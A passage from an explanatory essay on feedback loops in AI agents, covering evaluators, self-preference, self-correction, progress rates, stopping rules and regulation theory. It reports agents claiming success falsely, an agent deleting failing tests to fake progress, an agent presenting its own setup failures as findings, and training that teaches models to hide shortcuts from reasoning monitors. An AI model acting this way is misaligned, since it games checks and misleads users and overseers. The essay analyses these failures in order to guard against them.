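| Stronger model | 9 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Grounded evaluator | 8 | 0, by definition | 0, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The stronger model was much more critical than the agent but not much better at telling which changes helped. It accepted five of the eight changes that helped and four of the ten that didn't. Deciding by coin toss would on average have accepted four of the eight and five of the ten, so the model beat chance by one decision in each group.

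Its reasons were still sensible. It approved a large styled banner with a list of benefits because the banner seemed to make signing up easier, but the heavier page lost 23 signups. It rejected two rewrites because their links appeared to be broken, but they would have gained 15 and 16 signups. It could measure the page's size and the length of the text, but it had read nothing that showed how much either mattered to these visitors.

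One run with the agent's own claims as the evaluator shows how a loop can gain and then lose ground without noticing.

| Round | Change | Effect on signups | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two early steps | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a clear headline and button | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Added text about other satisfied users above the button | −6 | 98 |
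| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named customer | −6 | 91 |

For three rounds, the obvious improvements worked, so the agent's claims were correct. When it ran out of obvious improvements, it applied other standard advice about web pages, which did not work on these visitors. An observer who checked the claims only during the first half of the run would have found no errors.

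Park and Choi then gave the same evaluators a task where they could see whether a change helped. The page had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, the process had to have exactly three steps, and the text had to be 40 to 80 words long. The stronger model now accepted only changes that brought the page closer to these requirements. So its earlier wrong acceptances had come from missing information, not from general leniency or incompetence. When acceptance depended on the agent's own claims, half of the accepted changes still brought no improvement.

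That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment measures what happens when nobody questions an agent's claims. The harness accepted any change that came with an edited file and a reason, so the agent never checked its work against the requirements in a separate step. An agent told to look for reasons to reject its own changes might have done better.

The experiment was also small, with only three runs of six rounds per condition, all using the same agent model. The simulated visitors responded to four features, whose weights the researchers chose. With other weights, testimonials might have raised signups, and the agent's judgment would have looked better. Park and Choi therefore make claims about the existence and direction of the gap between evaluators, but not about its size in other settings. They do cite research on online experiments in which roughly two thirds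 of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measured result, so the agent's 56% is not unrealistic.

The grounded evaluator's perfect record was guaranteed because it used the same signup count that the researchers used to score its decisions. Real signup figures arrive late and vary by chance, so an evaluator that relied on them would make mistakes. The measure it relies on can also be too narrow. In one run, removing the verification step brought seven more signups, but the stronger model rejected the change on the grounds that unverified accounts would inflate the count. The simulation counted this rejection as an error, though many website owners would have agreed with it.

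The grounded evaluator seems to help more by blocking bad changes than by informing the agent. When it returned only its verdict, without the signup figures, runs still ended at 110 signups on average, compared with 113 when the agent saw the figures.

### Do models favour their own work?

Models also overlook mistakes that are plainly visible in their text, so missing information cannot explain every failure. One proposed reason is self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own output above equally good work from elsewhere. In an early measurement described in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, models scored news summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the score each model gave its own summary with the one it gave another source's summary of the same article. If GPT-4 gave Claude 2's summary a 2 and its own a 3, Claude's share of the total was 2/(2 + 3),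 or 0.4, where 0.5 would be neutral. GPT-4 was much better than the two weaker models at recognising which summaries it had written. As Park and Choi note, the study also found that models which were better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

This correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models (2025)* lists other possible explanations. The model's own output may really be better, although the preference persists after researchers control for quality. The model may favour text that seems familiar, as its own does. Or it may treat a certain style as good, and therefore both write in that style and reward it, in which case it would score another writer's text in the same style just as highly.

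In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so, as reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Agents can also misjudge their work without comparing it with anyone else's. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round, which GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures, which its own setup had caused, as a key finding about what the models could do. A failure to check where the number came from is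 enough to explain this error, without assuming that the agent favors its own work.

Not every study finds a strong preference. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with differently trained characters mark the same stories. A judge's character affected the marks it gave, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

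Even a strong self-preference would affect some feedback loops more than others. When an agent compares its fifth draft with its fourth, it wrote both, so a uniform preference for its own work doesn't change which one it ranks higher. The preference does damage when the agent decides whether its work meets an absolute standard or whether to replace it with someone else's.

### The same mistake under another label

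In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) propose a rival explanation for why models overlook errors. An agent's context labels each piece of text by its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers suspected that models rarely challenge their own reasoning because it is labelled as their own, regardless of its content.

They planted a wrong statement in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and selected tasks in which the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions, they also added an exact copy of the statement as a user message, a tool output or a memory entry. Another model judged whether the answer explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

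| Model and task | Mistake identified when it appears only in the model's reasoning | With the most effective added label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |

Relabelling raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In the other two, the models already identified most of the mistakes, and the increase was not statistically significant. Each combination had 30 tasks.

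Repeating the statement draws attention to it, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the rate rose by only 7 points when the researchers placed the copy inside Qwen2.5's own reasoning. Putting the copy in unlabelled tags raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and adding the memory label raised it to 70%. General warnings either had no effect or lowered the rate. When the researchers warned Qwen2.5 that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it identified the mistake in 3% of cases.

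These results are strong evidence that the label affects whether a model names a mistake, but much weaker evidence that it affects whether the model gets the answer right. The models had often worked out the correct result without mentioning the wrong one, and relabelling did not significantly change the accuracy of their final answers. The experiment therefore does not show that relabelling raises the correction rate in self-review.

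A separate test did show an effect on final answers. The researchers took arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 had solved correctly and inserted a wrong statement. The model adopted the statement 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3% of the time when it appeared under an outside label. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised the rate from 3% to 70%.

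The planted mistakes also limit what the experiment can show about the label, because, like the slips in the leaflet, they were errors the model could recognise when it checked them. Chen and colleagues did not test errors that come from the model's own misconceptions, and a model that has a misconception has no basis for rejecting it when the user repeats it. Their method also requires someone to know which statement to relabel, and an agent that could reliably identify its own wrong statements would already have solved most of the problem.

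Role labels and self-preference may therefore explain different failures. A role label can stop a model from criticising a mistake it is able to detect, while self-preference can make it rate adequate work as excellent. A misconception can persist whatever the label. A developer could tell these causes apart by showing the model its own errors labelled as coming from another source. Relabelling won't help with errors that the model still approves.

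Asking the model to explain a mistake afterwards is no substitute for feedback from outside the agent, because the explanation also comes from the agent. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* compared six frontier models' explanations of their errors with the models' accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that the explanations could fail to match.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

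Developers also use a model's written reasoning as a sensor, because it can reveal that the model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Training can make this sensor unreliable, for example if a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Before the penalty, the model takes a shortcut in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 30 of them. Afterwards, it takes a shortcut in 38 tasks and mentions it in 5. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see mentions fall from 30 to 5 and conclude that the penalty was working, although unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 10 to 33.

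A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. If the shortcut still earns a reward, leaving it out lets the model keep that reward, so training makes the omission more common. Park and Choi cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues as evidence that training can teach an agent to get around a monitor that reads its reasoning. To count the unmentioned shortcuts, the developer needs evidence besides the model's own account.

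## Judging the rate of progress and deciding when to stop

A loop with an accurate sensor can still waste time if it measures only the discrepancy between the current state and the goal, because it reacts the same way whether that discrepancy is shrinking quickly or has not changed for hours. Carver and Scheier's second loop measures how fast the discrepancy is shrinking.

### A loop that senses speed

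Suppose two students each have six pages of an essay left to write. One wrote four pages this morning after planning on two. The other has spent a week on four pages. The first loop registers the same discrepancy for both students, but the second compares each student's rate of progress with the rate that student expected. Write *e*ₜ for the discrepancy after round *t* and *v*\* for the expected rate. The actual rate is

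*v*ₜ = *e*ₜ₋₁ − *e*ₜ

and the second loop acts on the difference between *v*\* and *v*ₜ.

In Carver and Scheier's account, a person experiences this difference as a feeling. Slower progress than expected feels bad and leads to more effort, while faster progress feels good and leads to "coasting", or easing off. A student with six pages left can therefore be cheerful while one with half a page left is miserable. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* presents coasting as one of two predictions that set the theory apart. The other is that approaching something and avoiding something can each produce both good and bad feelings. For example, someone trying to stay out of debt feels relief when the danger recedes quickly and anxiety when it does not.

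People usually pursue several goals at once, so easing off on one can help with the others. *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) describes Carver's proposal that a bad feeling raises a goal's priority, while a good one frees attention for other goals. The person then does well enough on all of them instead of as well as possible on one.

People who fall behind and expect to fail may give up, which Carver and Scheier call disengagement. Ntoumanis and Sedikides say that disengagement stops failures from accumulating and frees resources for other goals.

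### Do people ease off when they are ahead?

Fulford and colleagues followed 24 people, half of them with bipolar disorder, as they each pursued three goals. Three times a day for three weeks, participants rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected next, on scales from 0 to 4. Later effort rose by about 0.25 points for each point by which progress fell short of expectation, and dropped by about 0.34 points for each point by which progress exceeded it. People with bipolar disorder reduced their effort less than the others did after good progress but responded similarly to poor progress.

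Part of this pattern could arise without a second loop. If a person's effort varies at random around 2 and progress follows effort, an unusually energetic morning will produce more progress than expected, and effort will then fall back towards 2 anyway. The difference between the groups is harder to explain this way, but each group had only 12 people.

Experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers can control the feedback people receive. In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver found that making better progress than needed towards one goal lowered people's later performance on it and raised their performance on an alternative goal. Their second experiment showed that feelings helped to cause both changes. In a daily study, Seo and Patall likewise found that college students who felt good about their academic progress tended to spend less time on their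 academic goals the next day, especially if they felt proud.

The main objection is that good feelings often seem to help people keep going. In *Motivational and emotional determinants of health goal progress in inflammatory bowel disease*, patients who reported more positive emotions later perceived more progress towards their health goals, and progress in turn predicted positive emotions. This counts against any simple rule that feeling good reduces effort, although the study measured perceived progress rather than effort. Someone who eases off for a day may also still pursue a rewarding goal for longer.

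The kind of good mood also matters. *How Positive Affect Modulates Proactive Control* found that people in a calm good mood prepared less for an upcoming task than people in an excited one. The evidence suggests that people often coast for a short time when they are ahead, but not that happiness generally makes them coast.

### Forty failing tests and twenty rounds

A harness can calculate an agent's rate of progress directly, without anything like a feeling. Suppose a coding agent has 40 failing tests and 20 rounds to repair the program. In the first five rounds, it clears 6, 5, 1, 0 and 0 of them. The rate needed in each round is the number of tests still failing divided by the number of rounds left.

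| Round | Rate needed | Tests cleared | Tests still failing | First loop | Second loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 6 | 34 | Continue | Ahead |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 | 29 | Continue | Ahead |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 28 | Continue | Behind |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 28 | Continue | Behind |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0 | 28 | Continue | Behind: change method |

The first loop detects 28 failing tests and has the agent continue, as it has in every round. Over the last three rounds, the agent fixed only one test. At that rate, the remaining 15 rounds would fix five more and leave 23 failing. An agent that has stopped making progress needs a different method rather than more effort, such as looking for one cause behind all 28 failures.

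The result depends on how many rounds the second loop averages. Over the whole run, the agent has cleared 2.4 tests per round, which is above the 1.9 it now needs. If it continues to clear none, this average won't fall below the required rate until round 7. Averaging over more rounds delays the warning, but judging by a single round can cause a false alarm.

An agent can go several rounds without visible progress even when its method is working. For example, an agent that is replacing a component used throughout the program might pass no tests for four rounds and then all 28 in the fifth. A low rate of progress is a good reason to review the method, but it does not show that the method has failed or which method to try next.

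Now suppose the agent deletes ten failing tests in round 6 and ten more in round 7. The number of failures drops to 18 and then to 8, although the program has not improved. The second loop measures a rate of ten per round, more than five times the rate needed, so it no longer prompts the agent to change its method. If the loop works as it does in people, it also lets the agent ease off.

The second loop reports false progress because it calculates the rate from the first loop's readings. If the count always missed three failures, the error would cancel out and the difference between two counts would still be right. But when the agent deletes tests, the error changes from round to round and appears as progress. A harness can prevent this by keeping a copy of the original 40 tests that the agent cannot change and counting how many of those pass, which here would stay at 12.

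### Stopping too soon and carrying on for nothing

The exit in the test-operate-test-exit sequence can fail in two opposite ways. In a premature exit, the agent stops before meeting its goal. In unproductive persistence, it keeps acting although nothing changes, either because it has already finished or because its method does not work. A stricter exit test reduces premature exits but can prolong runs that should end.

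A premature exit does the most harm when the agent also reports success, because the user then has no reason to check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

Advani examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by agents from eight model families. A program compared the final state of the database with the required one and found 1,730 failures. Judged by the wording of the agent's last message, 616 of these (about 6% of all runs) were false successes, in which the agent claimed to have completed the task. Another 753 were honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over, and the rest were unclear.

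| Setting | False successes, as a share of failures |
|---|---|
| Airline and retail | 45% to 48% |
| Telecom | 3% |
| AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps | 75.8% |

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check the state. This could discourage false claims, but Advani presents the idea only as a hypothesis because just one domain worked this way. The AppWorld figure covers 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded its own verdict. It excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

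The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to produce arguments that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes, because an agent that refunds the wrong amount can still correctly report that it issued a refund. Human reviewers agreed with the labels for 91.5% of 200 sampled failures, so labelling errors cannot explain most of the result.

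Other language models were poor at detecting false success from the record of a run. Advani measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. The best of five judges scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving a judge the complete task specification did not help.

The judges also rated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes. They seem to have taken a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored about 83% on tasks it had not seen. When each method selected 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the runs the classifier selected were false alarms, and its score fell to about 69% or less when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. The classifier had learned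 how agents talk about particular tasks, and it still had no access to the database.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that failed to stop after completing its task. The researchers asked it to calculate the average profit in a spreadsheet. It found the right answer early but kept rereading the file and repeating the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. They call such persistent, ineffective action "operational hallucination" and attribute it to agent loops that do not check progress or completion against a reliable record of the state.

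A run counted as stuck if it contained three identical tool calls in a row. When seven models began work without first being asked to reflect, 9 of 28 runs got stuck. One of the nine was on the legitimate spreadsheet task. The other eight were on tasks the agent should have refused, such as deleting a patient's record for fun, so conflict over the request may have contributed.

This pilot study used four tasks and models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is today. The rule of three identical calls would miss an agent that alternated between two useless actions, and it would wrongly flag one that was sensibly checking whether a long job had finished. The second loop alone would not solve the spreadsheet case, because the rate of progress is zero both when an agent is stuck and when it has nothing left to do. The agent also needs the first loop to distinguish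 these cases.

### How quickly agents recover from their own errors

A supervisor that steps in at the first sign of trouble may interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents recover without help. They identified 1,403 errors across 1,259 runs of desktop and web tasks. Language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

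The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake two steps after the click and returned to the airline's site three steps later.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from which the agent recovered | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median time to recovery | 2 steps | 3 steps |
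| Longest time to recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

In 553 of the 725 recoveries, the agent visibly noticed the error, typically after about one step. The time from noticing to recovery varied more, so noticing an error did not always lead to a quick repair. In the other 172, the agent recovered without any sign that it had noticed a mistake. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%, but the median recovery time was two steps for both.

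Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete a task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. The 60% figure may partly reflect easier tasks, where both recovery and completion are more likely.

Duan and colleagues argue that early intervention can waste effort and deprive the agent of useful experience. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. However, some types of error are easier to fix than others, which would produce the same difference even if the agents learned nothing. The researchers also never intervened, so they did not measure what is lost by intervening early.

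Their figures do show how many interventions would be unnecessary. A supervisor that responded to every error at once would spend about half of its interventions on errors the agent would have fixed anyway. Waiting would improve the odds. Of every 100 errors on desktop tasks, about 45 last until the end of the run. Roughly half of the other 55 are gone within two steps, leaving about 73 open errors, so the share that needs help rises from 45% to about 62%. (Some errors that lasted may have occurred so late that the agent had no time to fix them.)

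A supervisor could also predict which errors will last. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the researchers' prediction method found only 64% of the lasting errors, and 72% of the errors it flagged did last. Intervening on the other 28% would be unnecessary, and unnecessary advice can do damage, as the periodic advisor did in the comparison with LivePlan.

The right delay also depends on whether the action is reversible. If an agent opens the wrong menu, a supervisor can wait two steps, and a rollback rule can undo many faulty edits. But the check has to happen before an action that can't be undone, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

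### How agent products decide that a goal is met

Several agent products now let a user set a goal and leave the agent to work on it for hours. These products differ in which model applies the test for stopping and what information that model has access to.

| Product | What decides that the goal is met | What it can see | Other ways the run can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A separate small model, after each turn | The goal and the conversation so far | It judges the goal impossible, the user clears it, or certain errors occur |
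| Codex | The agent doing the work | Its context and whatever it inspects with its tools | The user pauses or clears the goal, or the token budget runs out |
| Hermes | A separate lightweight model, after each turn | The agent's last response, checked against the goal | The user pauses or clears the goal, or the turn budget runs out |

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the small model that evaluates the goal returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, the agent receives the model's reason as guidance for its next turn. A verdict of "impossible" ends the run. The small model cannot run commands or open files, so Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* advises users to choose a condition that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a passing test run.

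OpenAI made goal mode generally available in its coding agent, Codex, on 21 May 2026 (gihyo.jp, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the goal text both as the starting prompt and as the criterion for deciding whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* adds that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", and recommends naming the commands or files that will prove progress.

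According to Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), Codex's instructions require it to turn a goal into a checklist and match each requirement to evidence before marking the goal as complete. Passing tests are not enough if the goal includes requirements the tests don't cover.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, uses an approach inspired by Codex but has a separate model decide when to stop. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, this model checks whether the agent's last response satisfies the goal.

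Codex can open a file to check it, but a misunderstanding that caused errors in the work can also cause errors in the check. The evaluator in Claude Code did not do the work, but it depends on what the agent has brought into the conversation. The evaluator in Hermes has even less evidence if it reads only a closing message. Advani's results give reason to doubt such evaluators but do not test them directly, because the judges in that study were older models and a coding conversation often contains test results that a customer-service conversation lacks.

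The agent that deleted its failing tests could pass Claude Code's exit test if the goal said only "all tests pass". Anthropic recommends also stating what must not change, such as other test files. As proof, the user can ask for the output of a command that lists changed files, which would show the evaluator any deletion.

To prevent unproductive persistence, Claude Code also returns control to the user if the agent replies to the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. This rule would not stop the agent with 28 failing tests, because it keeps using tools to run the tests in every round, even without making progress. A user can limit how long such an agent runs by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the evaluator again judges from the conversation.

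Claude Code users can put checks that should not depend on the conversation in a Stop hook, which is a script or prompt that runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. Such a script could run the protected copy of the 40 tests and keep the agent working until they pass.

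## Whether a loop can correct itself without outside information

A script that runs a protected set of tests brings in information from outside the model. An agent that only rereads its own work has no such source, and a short argument seems to show that rereading can never help:

1. The same model produces the answer and the critique, working on the same task.
2. The critique therefore adds no information about the right answer.
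3. Without new information, accuracy cannot rise.

Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% on logic formulas by revising its own answers, so the argument must fail somewhere.

### Limits of information and limits of computation

Most experiments on self-review use the same model and the same task, but a careless experimenter can easily let outside information in. If a user asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer, the question reveals that the answer is wrong. Researchers avoid this by asking the model to review every answer.

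The claim that the critique adds no information rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Write *T* for the true answer, *X* for everything the model has to work with (the task and whatever it learned in training), and *Y* for the critique. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *X*) measures how much *X* reduces uncertainty about *T*. The model derives the critique from *X* alone, and for such a chain *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the standard result:

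*I*(*T*; *X*, *Y*) = *I*(*T*; *X*)

Someone who already had *X*, and could make full use of it, would learn nothing more about the truth from *Y*. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the model's random choices have no connection with the truth.

The mistake lies in the step from information to accuracy, because a first answer may use only part of the information in *X*. Imagine an ideal reasoner with the same information and unlimited time, which always picks the most probable answer. Its accuracy, *A*\*, is the average probability of that answer:

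*A*\* = average of max P(*T* = *t* | *X*), with the maximum taken over the possible answers *t*

Self-review can't raise accuracy above *A*\*, but it can raise it towards *A*\* if the first answers fall short.

Suppose the task is to split 8,051 into two smaller factors. The number determines its factors completely, so *A*\* is 100%. A model that answers at once may still guess 79 × 103. Multiplying these gives 8,137, so the model can reject the guess and keep looking without learning anything from outside. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, whereas someone who divides 8,051 by each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to reach 83. (Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² finds the factors immediately, so the gap between checking and producing depends on the method.)

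*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute. By the usual measure, an intercepted message in code contains a good deal of information about the enemy's plans, but an observer who can't decode it can't use any of it. Decoding the message creates usable information, so the data processing inequality fails for usable information, though it still holds for the usual measure. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) describes an eminent physicist demanding to know how computation could increase information when Shannon's theory rules it out. It answers that the increase is relative to whoever uses the computation. Someone who needs a number gains by going from 3 × 5 to 15, although the two are equal.

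Suppose an agent has to predict whether a new headline will raise signups among a website's visitors. Among headlines the agent can't tell apart, 40% raise signups. An ideal reasoner would always predict failure and be right 60% of the time, so *A*\* is 60%. An optimistic agent that always predicts success is right 40% of the time, and reflection could raise that to 60%. More reflection can't raise it further, because whether a headline works depends on facts about the visitors that the agent doesn't have. Park and Choi's stronger evaluator was in this position when it judged changes to the signup pages.

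### When checking is as hard as solving

Even when a model has enough information, checking an answer may be as hard as producing it. According to *MatSciBench* (2025), checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly the same knowledge and numerical care as solving the problem. When five models without extended reasoning reviewed their answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. The drop was largest on easy questions and smallest on hard ones, as the break-even condition predicts.

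When the models failed to correct a wrong answer, they repeated it in 56.1% of cases. About a quarter of their successful corrections fixed conceptual errors rather than careless slips, which suggests that a model sometimes has the right idea available but fails to use it the first time.

Review can also improve reasoning without changing the answer. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reached the right number through unjustified assumptions, noticed the gaps when it critiqued its own work, and then verified the missing conditions. In the same experiment, the final-answer accuracy of o3-mini and o4-mini rose by 2% to 5% after one round of critique, which is only one or two more correct answers on 40 problems.

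### What a regulator cannot register

Ashby, who built the homeostat, asked how much any regulator can achieve. His 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance determines the row, and the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where they meet. In this example, the regulator's goal is the outcome *a*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
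|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

It can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ.

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the least variation in outcomes that a regulator can achieve. It assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column, so that under a fixed response different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a particular outcome for at most one disturbance. With *m* responses, the regulator can bring at most *m* disturbances to the same outcome, so *n* disturbances must lead to at least *n*/*m* different outcomes. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. If variety *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

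*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

If the surroundings absorb some of the disturbance, as thick walls do for a heated room, the minimum is lower by a constant.

The law of requisite variety is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a table, so no new machine can overturn it. But it doesn't guarantee that a regulator with many responses will succeed. The regulator can choose the wrong ones, and some rows of the table may not contain the desired outcome.

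A monitor can't correct for differences it doesn't detect. Suppose the regulator can't distinguish disturbance 1 from disturbance 2 and must treat them alike. Response α gives *b* and *a*, β gives *a* and *c*, and γ gives *c* and *b*, so every response fails for at least one of the two. If the disturbances are equally common, no strategy, including a random one, gets more than half of these cases right. *The Law of Requisite Variety* draws the same conclusion for active regulation in general, that the same reaction to two different disturbances leaves two different results.

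An agent that approves a company's invoices only by reading them can't distinguish between two identically worded invoices for 20 chairs when only one of the suppliers delivered any. If 5% of such invoices are for goods that never arrived, approving them all produces a 5% error rate, and rereading them can't reduce it. The agent needs a delivery record. The same limit applies to any monitor, including a human, that sees only the invoices. An agent can still correct itself when its own work contains the information it needs. For example, if it factors a number incorrectly, it can detect the error by multiplying the factors.

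The claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is often called the good regulator theorem, but they proved something narrower. In their setup, *S* is the state of the system, *R* is the regulator's response and *Z* is the outcome, which *R* and *S* determine together. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z*, a measure of unpredictability, as low as possible.

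If a regulator sometimes gives two responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it can make outcomes more predictable by giving the response with the more common outcome more often and the other less often. Such a regulator is therefore not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them, so its response is a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

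The proof's "model" is only this function. A switch that turns on a heater whenever the room is cold has one, though it contains no picture of the room. Low entropy doesn't mean a good outcome either, since a machine that holds a bedroom at exactly 5 °C does as well by this measure as one that holds it at 20 °C. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the proof also assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly, and calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading its author had seen on any mathematics paper. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model.

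*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* shows that a regulator needs a stored model if it must decide optimally, receives its information in stages, must store as little as possible, and could face many different problems depending on the later information. It then has to store the probabilities of the possible states, given the evidence so far, and nothing else. An agent is in roughly this position when its harness compresses a long record before the user asks the next question. None of these results implies that an agent cannot evaluate its own work.

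### Is the bias in self-evaluation structural?

Liu (2026) claims in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent is more likely than an outside evaluator to find its own reasoning valid, because the same model produces the work and the verdict. Liu calls this a structural property, "not a training deficiency", and lists it as one of 22 properties that supposedly make disorder in agent systems grow over time.

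The claim is partly right, because a model's misconceptions affect its checking as well as its work. But an evaluator that shares a misconception with the author misses certain errors, which doesn't mean it leans towards approval in general. The models that Samanta and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about a quarter of the correct answers they judged, so a model can also be too harsh on its own work.

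Liu's experiments, which include more than 40,000 trials, don't test the claim, because none of them compares an agent's verdict on its own work with an outside verdict. The trials cover passing information between agents, recovering from failures, writing to the same files at once, and completing simple tasks. The general law is also doubtful. According to Liu, disorder grows exponentially, by about 0.46% per round, but Liu defines disorder as a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1. A system that started at 0.05 would reach the maximum of 1 after about 650 rounds and could not grow more disordered after that.

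*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that training is one reason models fail to correct their own errors. Most of the models tested corrected errors in outside text more readily than errors in their own output. They also used more words that signal a correction when the error came from outside, 179.5% more on one set of mathematics problems. The paper traces this to training examples, and almost all the examples written by reasoning models contain at least one such word. Inserting "But" or "However" prompted some corrections, so the models had an ability to correct themselves that they were not using. If one word, or a different role label on the same statement, can change whether a model objects, then using the same model to produce and check an answer does not by itself determine the size of the bias, though both steps still share the model's misconceptions.

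### Not knowing what is wrong and failing to fix it

A revision can fail because the model fails to identify what to change, or because it can't make the change even after the problem has been identified. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) separated these causes by controlling how much help a model received. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every one. Each model could revise its first answer up to four times.

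In one condition, the models received no help. In another, they received the checklist items that their last answer had failed. Two models also received the complete checklist without being told which items they had failed.

| Model | First answer | Revised without help | Revised with the full checklist | Revised with the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
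| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | Not tested | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | Not tested | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | Not tested | 30.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently make most of the necessary changes once it knew what they were. The checklist alone accounted for 44.5 of the 63 points between revising without help and revising with the failed items, and the rest came from learning which items the answer had failed. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split. When Lee and colleagues supplied only half of the items, models dealt with those but still struggled with the others.

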